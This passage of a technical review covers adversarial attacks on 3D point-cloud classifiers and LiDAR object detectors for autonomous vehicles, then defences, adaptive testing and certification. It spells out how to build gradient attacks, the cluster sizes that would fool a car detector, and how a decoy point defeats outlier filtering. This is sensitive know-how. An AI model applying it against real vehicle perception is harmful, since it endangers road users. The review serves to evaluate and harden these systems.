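The noise in ModelNet40-E depends on range and angle, which makes it closer to that of a LiDAR. With mid-range values from the lightest setting, the noise on a surface facing the sensor is equivalent to about 2.5 cm on a 5 m car, close to the 2 cm for the bare wall in Oxford. Alonso and colleagues also measured calibration error, the average gap between a network's confidence and its accuracy. If a network is overconfident throughout, as these mostly were under heavy noise, its average confidence is its accuracy plus the calibration error.

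| Network | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, light | Accuracy, heavy | Implied confidence, heavy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointNet | 88.9% | 65.1% | 33.8% | 76% |
| PointNet++ | 91.6% | 70.9% | 16.2% | 80% |
| DGCNN | 88.8% | 60.1% | 37.0% | 82% |
| CurveNet | 89.1% | 69.1% | 38.1% | 82% |
| PointMLP | 90.0% | 76.0% | 25.3% | 84% |
| Point Transformer v3 | 89.5% | 79.4% | 43.8% | 79% |
| SimpleView | 85.6% | 84.6% | 63.0% | 87% |

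PointNet++ was the most accurate on clean objects and the least accurate under heavy noise, where it labelled only one object in six correctly but its confidence was about 80%. A rule that rejects labels below 70% confidence would let many of these errors through. SimpleView was the most accurate under noise, which may be because it classifies flat images of the cloud projected from several sides, so a stray point changes only a few pixels. It was the least accurate on clean objects, probably because of how it was trained, since Sun and colleagues trained a SimpleView that was the best of their six models, with an error of 6.1%.

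*Robo3D* (Kong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) applied eight simulated corruptions at three severities to whole street scans from four driving datasets and tested 34 models. The corruptions are fog, wet ground, snow, motion blur, missing beams, crosstalk from other LiDARs, missing echoes from dark vehicles, and a change of sensor. The fog model weakens an echo from range R by the factor e^(−2αR), where α describes the fog's density. At α = 0.01 per metre, an echo from 50 m keeps 37% of its strength. If the fog scatters back more light than the weakened echo contains, the point moves to the fog's position.

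Some of the simulations are cruder. Motion blur, for example, is simulated by adding independent random jitter to every point, but real motion shifts neighbouring points together. At 60 km/h, a sensor that takes 0.1 seconds per rotation moves 1.7 m during each rotation. Tests of robustness to motion should simulate the resulting shift directly.

Robo3D scores models with two metrics that can rank them differently. Corruption error is a model's error divided by that of a fixed baseline (CenterPoint for detectors), and resilience rate is the share of clean accuracy that a model keeps. Suppose the baseline scores 40% under corruption, detector A falls from 60% to 45%, and detector B falls from 80% to 52%. B has the lower corruption error (48/60 = 0.80 against 55/60 = 0.92), but A has the higher resilience rate (75% against 65%). Kong and colleagues found a similar pattern in real models, where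 higher accuracy often went with lower corruption error while resilience stayed flat or fell. Accuracy under corruption is more useful than resilience rate for choosing a vehicle's detector.

### How to build an attack

Most attacks on networks that take points directly go back to the work of Xiang and colleagues, presented at a conference in 2019. They look for an altered cloud x′ that minimises

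f(x′) + λ · D(x, x′).

D is one of the first section's measures of change, and λ sets how heavily D counts. f is the gap between the highest score of any other class and the score of the attacker's target class, or zero once the target class has the highest score. If a network gives a bottle the scores 8 for bottle, 5 for vase and 2 for chair, and the target is "chair", f is 6. When f reaches zero, the search only reduces the size of the change.

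Shifting points takes five steps:

1. Run the cloud through the network and compute the objective.
2. Compute its gradient, which gives the direction in which moving each point raises the objective fastest.
3. Move every point a small step the opposite way.
4. Repeat, and store the smallest change so far that produced the wanted class.
5. Raise λ after a success or lower it after a failure, and start again. Xiang and colleagues tried ten values of λ for each object.

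This finds a small change that causes an error. To measure accuracy when each point can move only a fixed distance, a tester can instead use projected gradient descent. It follows the gradient of the error alone, and after each step it moves any point that has exceeded that distance back to the limit.

An attack that adds points needs good starting positions for them, since a new point could go anywhere. Xiang and colleagues copy the points at critical positions and shift the copies as above. An exact copy doesn't change the result of max pooling, so the attack starts from the network's original output. At the end, it discards copies that have hardly moved.

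Another version of the attack adds compact clusters of 32 points. It takes critical points from eight objects of the target class, groups nearby ones, and uses the largest groups as starting positions for the clusters. The attack succeeded in 78.8% of cases with one cluster, 98.2% with two and 99.3% with three. With three, each cluster was on average 0.18 across, or about 45 cm if the object is scaled to a car with a radius of 2.5 m. A single cluster had to be about 1.35 m across at that scale. Hanging three small objects near a real car is easier to imagine than shifting a thousand points on it by 2 cm each.

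Removing points has no gradient, because a point is either there or not. Arzberger and Tavakoli Kolagari (2025), in *Hi-ALPS*, describe how the attack PointCloud Saliency Maps gets around this by treating removal as a move to the centre of the object, where a point contributes little to the outline. The attack then uses the gradient to score how much each point's removal would matter, and drops the points with the highest scores. On PointNet an attacker can also drop critical points directly, but their neighbours partly replace them, so the attacker has to find the new critical points and repeat. *Understanding Key Point Cloud Features for Development Three-dimensional Adversarial Attacks* (2022) describes one such iterative attack and another that extends critical points to other networks.

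Other attacks make as few edits as possible. *Minimal Adversarial Examples for Deep Learning on 3D Point Clouds* (2020) shows an example in which PointNet misclassifies a cloud after the attack moves 15 of its 1,024 points (1.5%). A defence that relies on attackers changing a large share of the cloud would miss this attack.

### Keeping the shape, and attacking without the model

Moving points freely leaves a fuzzy surface that nobody could manufacture, so shape-preserving attacks allow only changes that still describe a solid object. Some redistribute points along the existing surface. These changes are hard to notice in a digital model, but an attacker can't reproduce the sideways shifts by sending false laser pulses to the sensor. Other attacks bend the surface itself. *Adversarial shape perturbations on 3D point clouds* deforms clouds directly and also describes an attack that optimises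 a surface through a simulated LiDAR. The simulation lets the attacker follow the gradient from the detector's output back to the object's shape, and it keeps the resulting points on the sensor's beams. This simulated attack is the most relevant digital test for judging the risk from shaped objects at the roadside.

All these methods are white-box attacks, which require access to the network's internals. An attacker without that access can build the attack on a similar network and try it on the target. Shifted clouds crafted on one PointNet transferred poorly, fooling PointNet++ in 3.9% of cases, DGCNN in 1.9%, and a second PointNet with different starting weights in 5.5%. These rates are no higher than the ordinary error rates of such networks, so some of the errors may not be due to the attack. The three clusters, crafted on the same PointNet, transferred better, fooling the second PointNet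 in 48.3% of cases and DGCNN in 16.9%.

Weak transfer is poor evidence of robustness, though. The same shifts succeeded every time on the network they were made for, and an attacker who buys the same vehicle may be able to extract its network. The other black-box attack is to query the real system many times and keep the edits that lower its confidence, which takes longer but doesn't require a copy.

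### Four detectors on nuScenes and Waymo

In *Comprehensive Robustness Analysis of LiDAR-based 3D Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (July 2026), Chandorkar, Krink and colleagues tested two older detectors, PointPillars and CenterPoint, and two newer ones, PillarNeSt and FocalFormer3D. They used the street datasets nuScenes, recorded with a 32-beam LiDAR, and Waymo, recorded with 64 beams.

Three of the five attacks shift, add or remove points to lower the detector's confidence, measured as the square root of the product of the class probability and an overlap score for the box. If the class probability stays at 0.9 and the overlap score falls from 0.64 to 0.16, the confidence halves from 0.76 to 0.38. The attack can succeed by making the box less accurate without changing the label. A fourth attack suppresses the internal features that contribute most to a detection and amplifies the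 others. The fifth, LiDAttack, is a black-box attack that tries many candidate edits, combines the best ones and occasionally accepts a worse one to avoid getting stuck.

The table shows the relative loss of average precision (AP), which combines how many objects a detector finds with how many of its boxes are correct. A fall from 80 to 60 is a relative loss of 25%. In each cell, the first number is for cars on nuScenes and the second is for pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, whom the study groups together.

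| Detector | Points shifted | Points added | Points removed | Features attacked | Black-box |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CenterPoint | 65.5 / 85.8% | 3.9 / 21.9% | 15.1 / 31.7% | 16.6 / 41.9% | −0.1 / 0.9% |
| FocalFormer3D | 38.9 / 81.5% | 7.8 / 31.8% | 20.6 / 34.8% | 17.5 / 30.1% | 0.3 / 2.6% |
| PillarNeSt | 20.2 / 38.9% | 32.2 / 54.8% | 24.6 / 41.1% | 8.0 / 19.4% | 0.0 / 0.4% |
| PointPillars | 10.0 / 23.9% | 85.4 / 36.5% | 25.9 / 17.7% | 8.6 / 26.1% | 0.0 / 1.0% |

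For cars, the detectors' order under point addition is the exact reverse of their order under point shifting, probably because they group points differently. CenterPoint and FocalFormer3D divide space into voxels, small boxes stacked in all three directions, while PillarNeSt and PointPillars divide it into pillars, vertical columns that run from the ground to the top of the scan.

A small shift often moves a point into another voxel. Suppose voxels are 10 cm wide, pillars are 20 cm wide, and a point moves 3 cm along each axis. The point has a 1 − 0.7³, or 66%, chance of leaving its voxel. It has a 1 − 0.85², or 28%, chance of leaving its pillar, since vertical movement can't take it out. Shifts empty some voxels and fill others, which changes the fine pattern the network learned.

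Adding a point has the opposite effect. In a voxel grid, a false point 1 m above a bonnet occupies its own voxel and does not change the values in the others. In a pillar, it shares a column with the true points on the bonnet. PointPillars takes the maximum within each column, so the false point can set many of the column's features, as in PointNet. PillarNeSt uses both the maximum and the average, which may be one reason it lost 32.2% of its AP for cars while PointPillars lost 85.4%.

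The strongest evidence for this explanation comes from CenterPoint and PillarNeSt, which use the same type of detection head but group points differently. CenterPoint loses 65.5% under shifting and 3.9% under addition, while PillarNeSt loses 20.2% and 32.2%. However, nobody changed the grouping in an otherwise identical detector. Chandorkar and colleagues also chose the attacks so that each design would face at least one suited to it, including addition for pillars and shifting for voxels. They therefore expected a reversal, and the experiment's contribution is to measure its size.

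On Waymo, the losses for cars under point shifting were 91.0% for CenterPoint, 88.5% for FocalFormer3D, 18.6% for PillarNeSt and 9.4% for PointPillars. The voxel detectors lost more than the pillar detectors on both datasets, and the gap was wider on the denser scans. The study concludes that density and robustness are largely unrelated, but two datasets are weak evidence for that because they differ in much more than the number of beams.

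Detection of pedestrians and people on two wheels suffered more than detection of cars in 18 of the 20 comparisons on nuScenes. The two exceptions were both for PointPillars, under addition and removal. Pedestrians and people on two wheels cover few voxels or pillars, so a few edits change a large part of the network's input. Results for cars alone would not have shown that CenterPoint and FocalFormer3D lost more than 80% of their AP for the most vulnerable road users.

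Relative losses can make a weak detector look good. On clean nuScenes scans, PointPillars scored 35.9 averaged over all classes, while FocalFormer3D scored 70.5, PillarNeSt 66.9 and CenterPoint 58.0. As a rough estimate, applying the relative losses for cars to these averages gives scores under point shifting of about 53 for PillarNeSt, 43 for FocalFormer3D, 32 for PointPillars and 20 for CenterPoint. PointPillars would rank third of the four despite having the smallest relative loss. Under point addition, its score would fall to about 5.

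Shifting points and attacking features both worked about as well on objects within 20 m as on those 35 to 50 m away, although nearby objects have many more points. Most of the attacks mainly caused detectors to miss real objects rather than report ones that weren't there. FocalFormer3D, which is designed to reduce missed objects, missed many when its input points were shifted.

The black-box attack had little effect, with losses mostly below 2.6%. Chandorkar and colleagues conclude from this that the detectors are robust to black-box attacks. That conclusion is too strong because it rests on only one black-box algorithm, which tightly limits its edits, and especially because Hi-ALPS caused far larger losses using simple rules and no gradients.

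All the edits in the study change coordinates in a file, and none had to be produced by a laser or physical object. The researchers trained PointPillars themselves on both datasets and PillarNeSt on Waymo, and they acknowledge that their settings may not be the best. PointPillars gave the most extreme results in both directions, so the test is worth repeating with a separately trained copy.

### Grading detectors by level

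A successful strong attack shows that a detector can fail, but not how weak an attack would be enough. Hi-ALPS addresses this with graded levels of edits that follow simple rules. Arzberger and Tavakoli Kolagari tested six detectors at levels 0 to 5 on KITTI, a dataset of street scans, changing either 25% or 50% of the points on every detected object.

| Level | Edit |
|---|---|
| 0 | None |
| 1 | Shift random points in random directions |
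| 2 | Shift random points towards the object's centre |
| 3 | Shift the outermost points towards the centre |
| 4 | Add or remove points at random places in the object's box |
| 5 | Add or remove points at the outer edge |
| 6 | Any optimised attack (defined but not run) |

Level 1 did little harm. When half the points changed, the detectors kept about 75% of their clean mean AP at level 2 and less than half at level 5. The figures for levels 4 and 5 are for adding or removing points, whichever did more damage. People could still recognise the objects. Because the edits don't exploit the weaknesses of any one network, Arzberger and Tavakoli Kolagari recommend trying better training data before complex defences.

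Levels 1 and 2 differ in both the direction and the size of the shifts, so comparing them doesn't separate the two effects. At level 1, a point can move by at most 1% of the diagonal of the object's box, or about 5 cm for a car. At level 2, it can move all the way to the centre, which may be 2 m away. Giving both levels the same maximum distance would help a tester see whether direction matters.

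A higher level also isn't always harder. With 25% of the points changed, some detectors did better at level 5 than at level 4. PointRCNN and PV-RCNN tended to keep the most accuracy, but there was no clear link between robustness and how a detector represents points. This differs from the 2026 study, possibly because simple rules aren't tailored to the particular weakness of a voxel or a pillar.

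The two studies also seem to disagree about which points matter. In Hi-ALPS, adding points at random places did more harm than removing them at random, but removing the outermost points usually did more harm than adding points there. Chandorkar and colleagues split each object into an inner box, 80% as large as the whole, and an outer shell. Among the five combinations of detector and attack that lost the most, removing inner points did more damage than removing outer ones. The studies used different detectors, data and definitions of "outer", so neither result is safe to generalise, and a removal test should cover both regions.

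When Hi-ALPS also changed points in the space around each object, every detector lost more accuracy. Detectors apparently use an object's surroundings to help detect it, so a test that changes only the object's own points can underestimate the effect of a nearby false object.

### Reporting errors that mislead

Counting objects that the detector had already missed overstates an attack's success. On clean KITTI scans, the six detectors in the Hi-ALPS study missed 25% to 31% of cars and 81% to 85% of pedestrians on average. The pedestrian figures seem high given an AP of 51 to 60, and averaging by scene may partly explain this. If a detector finds 19 of 100 pedestrians and an attack hides 5 of those, the attack's success rate is 5 of 19, or 26%. Counting every missed pedestrian would give 86%, and would give 81% even with no attack. Both studies avoid this error by counting only objects found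 in the clean scan.

Counting false alarms has a similar problem. KITTI labels only objects visible in the camera image, so a correct box around a car behind the recording vehicle counts as a false alarm. Testers should compare false alarms before and after the attack, or count only those in the labelled area.

The ranking of detectors by robustness can depend on how an attack edits the point cloud. PointPillars resists attack better than CenterPoint when the attack shifts points, but worse when it adds them. Evaluations need to report separate results for shifting, adding and removing points, with cars separate from pedestrians and cyclists.

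A correctly computed AP can still hide orientation errors. If the score is based on box overlap, a box that faces backwards can overlap the true one perfectly and count as correct. Software that forecasts the car's motion would then predict that it will drive the wrong way. Chandorkar and colleagues found that, among objects the detectors still found, errors were larger in orientation than in position or size. When points were missing, FocalFormer3D missed relatively few objects but gave many of the remaining boxes badly wrong orientations. A report should give the angle error for every object found, alongside the AP.

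The last error is to assume that an attacker could physically make every change a digital budget allows. Hi-ALPS changes up to half the points on every detected object in the scan, and compares the total number of changed points with the 6,000 false points that Sato and colleagues injected with a laser. Hi-ALPS acknowledges that the laser covered only 80 degrees, but the 6,000 figure also applies only to the VLP-16.

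A tester can make a gradient attack more realistic by keeping only the part of each step that lies along the beam. If g is the gradient for a point and b is the unit vector along its beam, that part is (g · b)b. For a gradient in a random direction, it is typically about 58% as long as g. A false point should also replace the true point on the same beam. After the search, the tester should add the measured placement errors, which are 10 cm per point and 35 cm per scan for the VLP-16, and count how often the attack still works over many random draws. Unrestricted digital edits are still useful for finding weaknesses, but the tester should report their success rate in a separate column from the rate under these limits.

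## Defending learned models and checking that the defence holds

A defence for a learned model can act on the input, the training process or the network itself. Researchers usually judge it by the model's accuracy under a set of attacks, but this accuracy measures robustness only if the attacks were designed to get around that defence.

### Filtering and rebuilding the input

Statistical outlier removal (SOR) deletes a point if its average distance to its k nearest neighbours exceeds

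μ + α·σ,

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of those distances over the whole cloud. With a common setting of k = 2 and α = 1.1, SOR would delete about 14% of a clean object's points if the distances followed a normal distribution. Classifiers tolerate this well. Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *APC*, report that PointNet's accuracy on clean ModelNet40 objects fell only from 87.6% to 86.3%.

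SOR works against attacks that leave stray points. In the same tests, under the shifting attack by Xiang and colleagues, it raised the accuracy of DGCNN (a network that builds features from each point's neighbours) from 4.3% to 87.8%. But the KNN attack removed most of this benefit by adding one term to the attacker's objective, which penalises points for drifting away from their neighbours. Under that attack, DGCNN with SOR scored only 31.7%.

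An attacker can also raise the threshold with a decoy. Suppose 999 points have neighbour distances of about 0.05, with a standard deviation of 0.015, which puts the threshold at 0.067. Adding one point 10 away from the rest raises the standard deviation to 0.31 and the threshold to 0.41. SOR then deletes the decoy but keeps other false points that it would otherwise have removed. Using the median and the median absolute deviation instead of μ and σ prevents this.

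On a whole LiDAR scan, a single threshold can delete distant objects. Suppose 80% of the points are 6 cm from their neighbours and the other 20%, on a wall 50 m away, are 31 cm apart. The mean distance is 11 cm and the standard deviation is 10 cm, so the threshold is 22 cm and SOR deletes the wall. A filter for a vehicle needs a threshold that grows with range.

DUP-Net runs statistical outlier removal (SOR), then uses a neural network to add points and fill in the surface. It can't restore a part that an attacker has removed completely. IF-Defense uses a network to estimate where the surface lies, then moves the points step by step until they fit it. Jung and colleagues tested both defences with PointNet on ModelNet40 and on ScanObjectNN, a set of real scanned objects with noise and missing parts.

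| Defence | Clean accuracy, ModelNet40 | Clean accuracy, ScanObjectNN | Average under 11 attacks, ModelNet40 | Time per object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.6% | 80.4% | 6.0% | – |
| SOR | 86.3% | 79.7% | 65.8% | Not reported |
| DUP-Net | 85.5% | 79.1% | 72.3% | 0.3 s |
| IF-Defense | 84.8% | 43.3% | 80.6% | 3.2 s |

IF-Defense appears to perform best under attack, but it nearly halves accuracy on clean real scans, probably because its surface network works properly only on complete shapes. DUP-Net similarly cut DGCNN's clean accuracy on ModelNet40 from 90.1% to 54.2%. Testing only PointNet on CAD models would have missed both failures.

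Diffusion purification adds random noise to the cloud in several steps, then uses a trained network to remove it. The noise alone does not undo an attack. If an attacker shifts each of 1,024 points by 0.01, the combined shift has a Euclidean length of 0.32. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 per coordinate is larger than the shift at any single point, but its standard deviation along the attack's direction is still only 0.02, a sixteenth of the combined shift. The denoising network must therefore remove the shift too, which is difficult if the altered shape still looks natural.

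Huang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *3D-ANC*, tested PointNet with a purifier that takes five steps in each direction. The purifier raised accuracy from 8.1% to 72.2% under GeoA3, an attack that limits changes in curvature, but only from 41.9% to 51.9% under HiT, which hides its changes in complicated parts of the surface.

### Why many early gains vanished

Early tests often computed the attack on the undefended classifier, passed the altered clouds through the defence, and counted how many the classifier then labelled correctly. This shows only whether the defence disrupts an attack that was not designed to get around it.

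SOR has no usable gradient because it either keeps or deletes each point, and a purifier that uses random noise gives a different gradient on every run. A gradient attack on the whole system therefore makes little progress, and accuracy looks high even though harmful changes still exist. This effect is called gradient obfuscation.

In *A Critical Revisit of Adversarial Robustness in 3D Point Cloud Recognition with Diffusion-driven Purification*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2023) identified gradient obfuscation as a major limitation of adversarial training on point clouds. They proposed a diffusion purifier, PointDP, and tested it with adaptive attacks.

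If a defence includes a step that has no gradient, an attacker can still run the defence normally but compute the gradient as if that step had left the cloud unchanged. This works well for SOR, because the surviving points do not move. If the defence is random, the attacker can average the gradient over many runs. Averaging over 100 independent runs shrinks the random part of the gradient tenfold.

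Newer defences have since used PointDP as a baseline, but they have been slower to adopt adaptive testing. None of the papers on the four newer classifier defences described below includes an adaptive attack, so their accuracy figures are upper limits on robustness.

Readers can still spot a weak test from published tables. An attacker can always leave a cloud unchanged, so a competent attack should never raise accuracy above its level on clean clouds. In the tests by Jung and colleagues, an adversarially trained PointNet scored 85.9% on clean objects and 86.0% under two of the attacks, so those attacks had practically no effect. Another warning sign is a direct attack that does less damage than examples made on a different network. An attacker with full access to the model could reuse those examples, so the direct attack did not search well.

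### A learned correction

APC (adversarial point counterattack) is a small network that Jung and colleagues place between statistical outlier removal (SOR) and the classifier. For each point, it combines a description of the nearest neighbours with one of the whole object and outputs a small shift, which it adds to the point. It learns to bring attacked clouds back to their clean originals, both in the positions of the points and in the features that the classifier computes from them.

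On ModelNet40, average accuracy under eleven attacks was 84.7% for PointNet, 84.9% for PointNet++ and 83.4% for DGCNN. On ScanObjectNN, the same models averaged 76.1%, 82.9% and 81.9% respectively under seven attacks. APC takes 2 milliseconds per object and hardly affects clean accuracy.

The variety of attacks in the training set matters. Versions trained on a single attack averaged 86.2% against that attack but 74.8% against the others. The final version for ModelNet40 was trained on three of the eleven attacks. On PointNet, it averaged 85.3% against the other eight, so it generalised, though most of those eight also shift points.

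Jung and colleagues also claim that APC transfers to new classifiers better than the other input defences. That holds for most pairs of networks, but not for APC trained with PointNet++ or DGCNN and then used to protect PointNet on ModelNet40, where it scored 77.2% and IF-Defense scored 80.6%.

An adaptive attack on APC would be easy to build because APC is an ordinary network, so an attacker can follow the gradient through it and the classifier together. Jung and colleagues describe no such attack. PointNet with APC scored 86.6% on clean objects and 86.7% under two gradient attacks, so those attacks evidently had no effect on the complete system. The 84.7% figure is therefore an upper limit and may be far too high.

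### Training on attacked and corrupted data

Adversarial training attacks the network during training and trains it on the attacked clouds. *Beyond Defenses* (Alonso, Li and Li, 2026) uses a typical version as a baseline. For each batch, this version takes 20 gradient steps to create the attack, within an L2 limit of 0.05, then gives the clean and attacked clouds equal weight. If the limit applies to the whole cloud of 2,048 points, a shift spread evenly across them moves each point by only 0.001, or about 3 mm on a car with a radius of 2.5 m. The network is then not trained on the 2.4 cm shifts in the attack by Xiang and colleagues.

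When adversarial training fails, it is typically against attacks that differ from those used in training. Huang and colleagues trained PointNet on one gradient attack, and its average accuracy under five attacks was 25.3%, compared with 39.5% for an undefended network. Jung and colleagues measured 76.1% accuracy for an adversarially trained PointNet under their eleven attacks. Mixing three attacks in training raised that to 80.1%, but for DGCNN the same mixture gave slightly lower accuracy than training on one attack.

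*Multimodal Robust Prompt Distillation for 3D Point Cloud Models* (Gu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) introduces MRPD, which trains a point cloud model to imitate three teachers. One uses depth images of the object, where changes made to fool a 3D network often lose their effect. The others are a strong 3D network and a text encoder that represents the class names. Training leaves out a teacher on any object whose true class is not among that teacher's top predictions. It adjusts only a few vectors, called prompts, and discards the teachers afterwards, so the defence adds no running time.

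The table gives the white-box results on ModelNet40. The last column covers the same eight attacks made on a separate PointNet++ and then transferred.

| | Clean | White-box average | White-box AdvPC | Transferred average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 71.0% | 21.1% | 0.0% | 46.9% |
| Adversarial training | 90.0% | 65.9% | 32.6% | 62.4% |
| MRPD | 90.5% | 72.6% | 40.0% | 65.7% |

MRPD also raises clean accuracy by almost 20 percentage points, so part of the rise from 21.1% to 72.6% is not a gain in robustness. Adversarial training has almost the same clean accuracy as MRPD, so MRPD's 6.7-point gain over it is a fairer measure. Some of MRPD's training data came from attacks using projected gradient descent (PGD), one of the eight attacks in the test. MRPD scored 89.1% against PGD.

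The transferred attacks did more damage than the direct ones. AdvPC, an attack designed to transfer between networks, left MRPD with 40.0% accuracy when aimed at MRPD itself and 26.4% when aimed at PointNet++. Some attacks have no fixed limit on how much they change the point cloud, so larger changes may explain part of the difference, but gradient obfuscation may also contribute. Taking the lower of the two results for each attack reduces the average accuracy to 65.0%. Gu and colleagues describe no adaptive attack, so this figure is also an upper limit on MRPD's accuracy under attack.

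Manifold-aligned point recognition (MAPR), the method in *Beyond Defenses*, trains the network without attacked clouds. It gives the network 17 additional numbers per point, which describe curvature and how position and density vary over larger and larger neighbourhoods. It also rotates and jitters each training cloud slightly and penalises any change in the prediction, more heavily if those 17 numbers hardly changed. Training takes 2 to 2.5 times as long as usual, which is about half as long as adversarial training.

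MAPR raised average accuracy across five networks and eight attacks by 20.0 percentage points on ModelNet40 and 8.8 on ScanObjectNN. PointNet++ on ModelNet40 went from 42.6% to 69.9%. Results on the real scans in ScanObjectNN are much weaker than the average indicates, with the five MAPR networks scoring between 6% and 26% under PGD with an L∞ limit. Adding SOR also doesn't always help a MAPR network as much as it helps an ordinary one. On ScanObjectNN, PointNet with SOR averaged 33.8% without MAPR and 31.3% with it.

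On ModelNet40, an attack built from the gradients of several other networks did more damage than direct L∞ PGD on all five MAPR networks. That attack also used momentum, so it may have searched better than PGD's 20 plain steps. Either way, testing with direct PGD alone overestimates the networks' robustness. Alonso and colleagues describe no adaptive attack. An adaptive attack would have to recompute the 17 numbers after every step and include them in the gradient, because an attack that holds them fixed controls only 3 of the network's 20 inputs per point.

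For a vehicle, training on natural corruption is at least as important as training on attacks. *Provisioning Robust and Efficient LiDAR Perception for Autonomous Driving* (Han, Shen and colleagues, 2026) trains detectors on each street scan together with a corrupted copy. The corruptions are rain, snow, two kinds of noise, and added or missing points. Training starts with the scans where corruption least changes the output of seven existing detectors and moves towards those where it changes the output most. The new detectors also have narrower layers and process fewer points or voxels.

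AP under corruption rose by 4.0 points across two datasets, two detector designs and three object classes. Latency fell by 14.4% and peak memory by 38.0%. These figures do not measure robustness to attack, adaptive or not.

The ordering has a flaw that is easy to fix. The sensitivity score is

confidence change + (1 − box overlap) + 0.5 × share of detections without a match,

where the first two terms are averages over matched boxes and count as zero if no boxes match. A scan that loses every detection therefore scores 0.5. A scan that keeps all its boxes, with an average confidence change of 0.3 and an average overlap of 0.6, scores 0.7 and comes later in training, although it is far less damaged. A larger weight on unmatched detections would put the two in the right order.

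### Changing the network

Max pooling lets one added point change many features, so one remedy is to replace it with the mean or the more robust median. If an attacker adds 51 points to 1,024, each feature's median shifts by at most about 2.5 percentile points in the original ranking. But the median can't correct a change that all the points share, so robust pooling helps mainly against a few added or badly displaced points.

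The median also ignores small parts of an object. If 5% of a mug's points lie on its handle, a feature that responds only to handles is near zero on the other 95%, so its median is near zero with or without the handle. Its maximum is high only if the handle is there. A designer who switches to the median should check the classes that depend on such details.

Mode pooling sorts a feature's values into bins and uses the fullest one. It ignores scattered outliers, but its output can jump when two bins are nearly tied. If the fullest bin holds 90 values and another holds 85, adding six points to the second makes it the fullest. The bin counts also have no usable gradient, so an ordinary gradient attack may fail while a direct search for six such points succeeds.

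Positional embeddings replace each coordinate x with values such as sin(2πfx) and cos(2πfx) for several frequencies f. These values stay between −1 and 1, so a distant false point can't produce an extreme input. However, high frequencies magnify small shifts. At f = 8, moving a point by 0.01 changes the sine by up to about 0.5. An embedding should be tested with small shifts of every point as well as distant outliers.

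3D-ANC separates the features of different classes by giving each class a direction, with the same fixed angle between every pair, and training the network to turn an object's features towards the direction of its own class. The directions can rotate together during training, and another loss term pushes features away from the most similar wrong class. For three classes the angle is 120 degrees, but for the 40 classes of ModelNet40 it is only 91.5 degrees, barely more than the typical angle between random directions in a high-dimensional space. Any benefit must therefore come from even spacing and tight clusters. It also depends on how far a small change in the point cloud moves the features, which the angles do not limit.

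Huang and colleagues report that 3D-ANC raised DGCNN's average accuracy under five attacks on ModelNet40 from 27.2% to 80.9%. It was less effective against attacks that preserve the object's shape. DGCNN with 3D-ANC scored 28.4% under one of these, SI, and averaged 69.3% over all nine attacks. The method adds almost no running time, and it slightly raised clean accuracy on ModelNet40. But on ShapeNet, a larger set of computer models, it lowered PointNet's clean accuracy from 78.6% to 74.1%.

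3D-ANC includes SOR, so an adaptive attack has to account for both the SOR filter and the class directions. Huang and colleagues describe no such attack, so their figures are upper limits too.

### Comparing the four classifier defences

The table collects results on ModelNet40. The averages for 3D-ANC cover all nine attacks instead of the five in its headline figure.

| Method | Network | Average under attack, before and after | Lowest result with the defence |
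|---|---|---|---|
| 3D-ANC (November 2025) | PointNet | 32.9% → 72.0% | 53.0% (SI) |
| MRPD (November 2025) | PointCLIP V2 | 21.1% → 72.6% | 26.4% (AdvPC, transferred) |
| APC (April 2026) | PointNet | 6.0% → 84.7% | 79.4% (point removal) |
| MAPR (May 2026) | PointNet | 37.9% → 53.1% | 23.1% (gradients from several networks) |

The last column is more useful, because an attacker can pick the most effective attack instead of using all of them equally. Even that figure may be too high, since the attacker can choose a different attack for each object. A tester should report the share of objects that survive every attack.

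The attacks in the table differed in strength, as the results for undefended PointNet show, so the table does not establish that APC is the most robust. Even attacks with the same name gave very different results. PointNet protected by SOR scored 16.7% under HiT in the tests by Jung and colleagues and 51.4% in those by Huang and colleagues. Under SI it scored 72.7% and 35.5% respectively. Choosing between these methods requires testing them against the same attacks with the same budgets.

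### A procedure for accepting a defence

Clean accuracy is best measured on scans from the vehicle's own sensor, using the network the vehicle will use, and reported separately for each class. On the 2,468 test objects of ModelNet40, an accuracy near 80% has a standard error of 0.8 percentage points, so a one-point difference between two defences may be due to chance.

Tests on natural corruption should include types of damage that the training data did not contain. For example, a detector trained on rain and snow should be tested on fog and missing beams. The tests should also compare the defence with a network that had only ordinary training on corrupted scans. If the defence does no better than that network on natural corruption and needs more resources, only a clear gain under adaptive attack would justify it.

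**Adaptive attack.** Test shifts, additions and removals separately:

1. Treat the filter, purifier and classifier as one system, and compute the gradient through all of it.
2. Replace any step without a usable gradient by an approximation, and average over repeated runs if the defence is random.
3. Maximise the gap between the best wrong class and the true class. Try several starting points, and increase the number of steps until accuracy stops falling.
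4. Add transferred examples and a search that uses only the system's outputs. Count an object as robust only if it survives everything.
5. Raise the budget until the attacker could replace the object's shape entirely. If accuracy doesn't fall close to zero, the attack is faulty and the test says nothing about the defence.

Run the attack with unrestricted digital edits, and again with edits that a laser or physical object could produce.

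**Running time** is best measured on the vehicle's computer, with as many objects as a busy scan contains. At the speeds Jung and colleagues report, processing 20 objects one after another would take 64 seconds per scan with IF-Defense, 6 seconds with DUP-Net and 0.04 seconds with APC, while a new scan arrives every 0.1 seconds. Published times are a poor substitute for this test. Huang and colleagues found that DUP-Net added only 0.5 milliseconds per object to PointNet's running time, about 600 times less than the 0.3 seconds in Jung and colleagues' study, perhaps because Huang and colleagues processed many objects at once. It helps to record the slowest scan as well as the average, because a late detection can be as dangerous as a missed one.

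## Proving that a classification cannot be changed

A robustness certificate is a proof that no change within a stated limit alters a model's output for a given input, so it does not depend on how strong the tested attacks were. The proofs are usually conservative, so an input without a certificate may still be robust.

A robustness certificate can hold for a wrong answer, as can an optimality certificate for a pose. If a network labels a cyclist as a tree, the certificate guarantees only that the label stays "tree". Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test objects that the network labels correctly and that have a certificate for a given budget. Certified accuracy is a lower bound on accuracy under any attack within that budget.

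Each certificate covers only certain edits. Some cover changes of any size to a few points, while others cover small shifts of every point, or rotations and other deformations of the whole object.

### Votes over random subsamples

PointGuard guarantees its classification against a limited number of moved, added or deleted points. It draws many random subsamples of k points from the cloud, classifies each one, and returns the label with the most votes. If k is small, most subsamples contain no altered point, so the attacker can influence only a minority of the votes.

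Suppose the attacker moves r of n points. The share of subsamples without an altered point is

C(n − r, k) / C(n, k),

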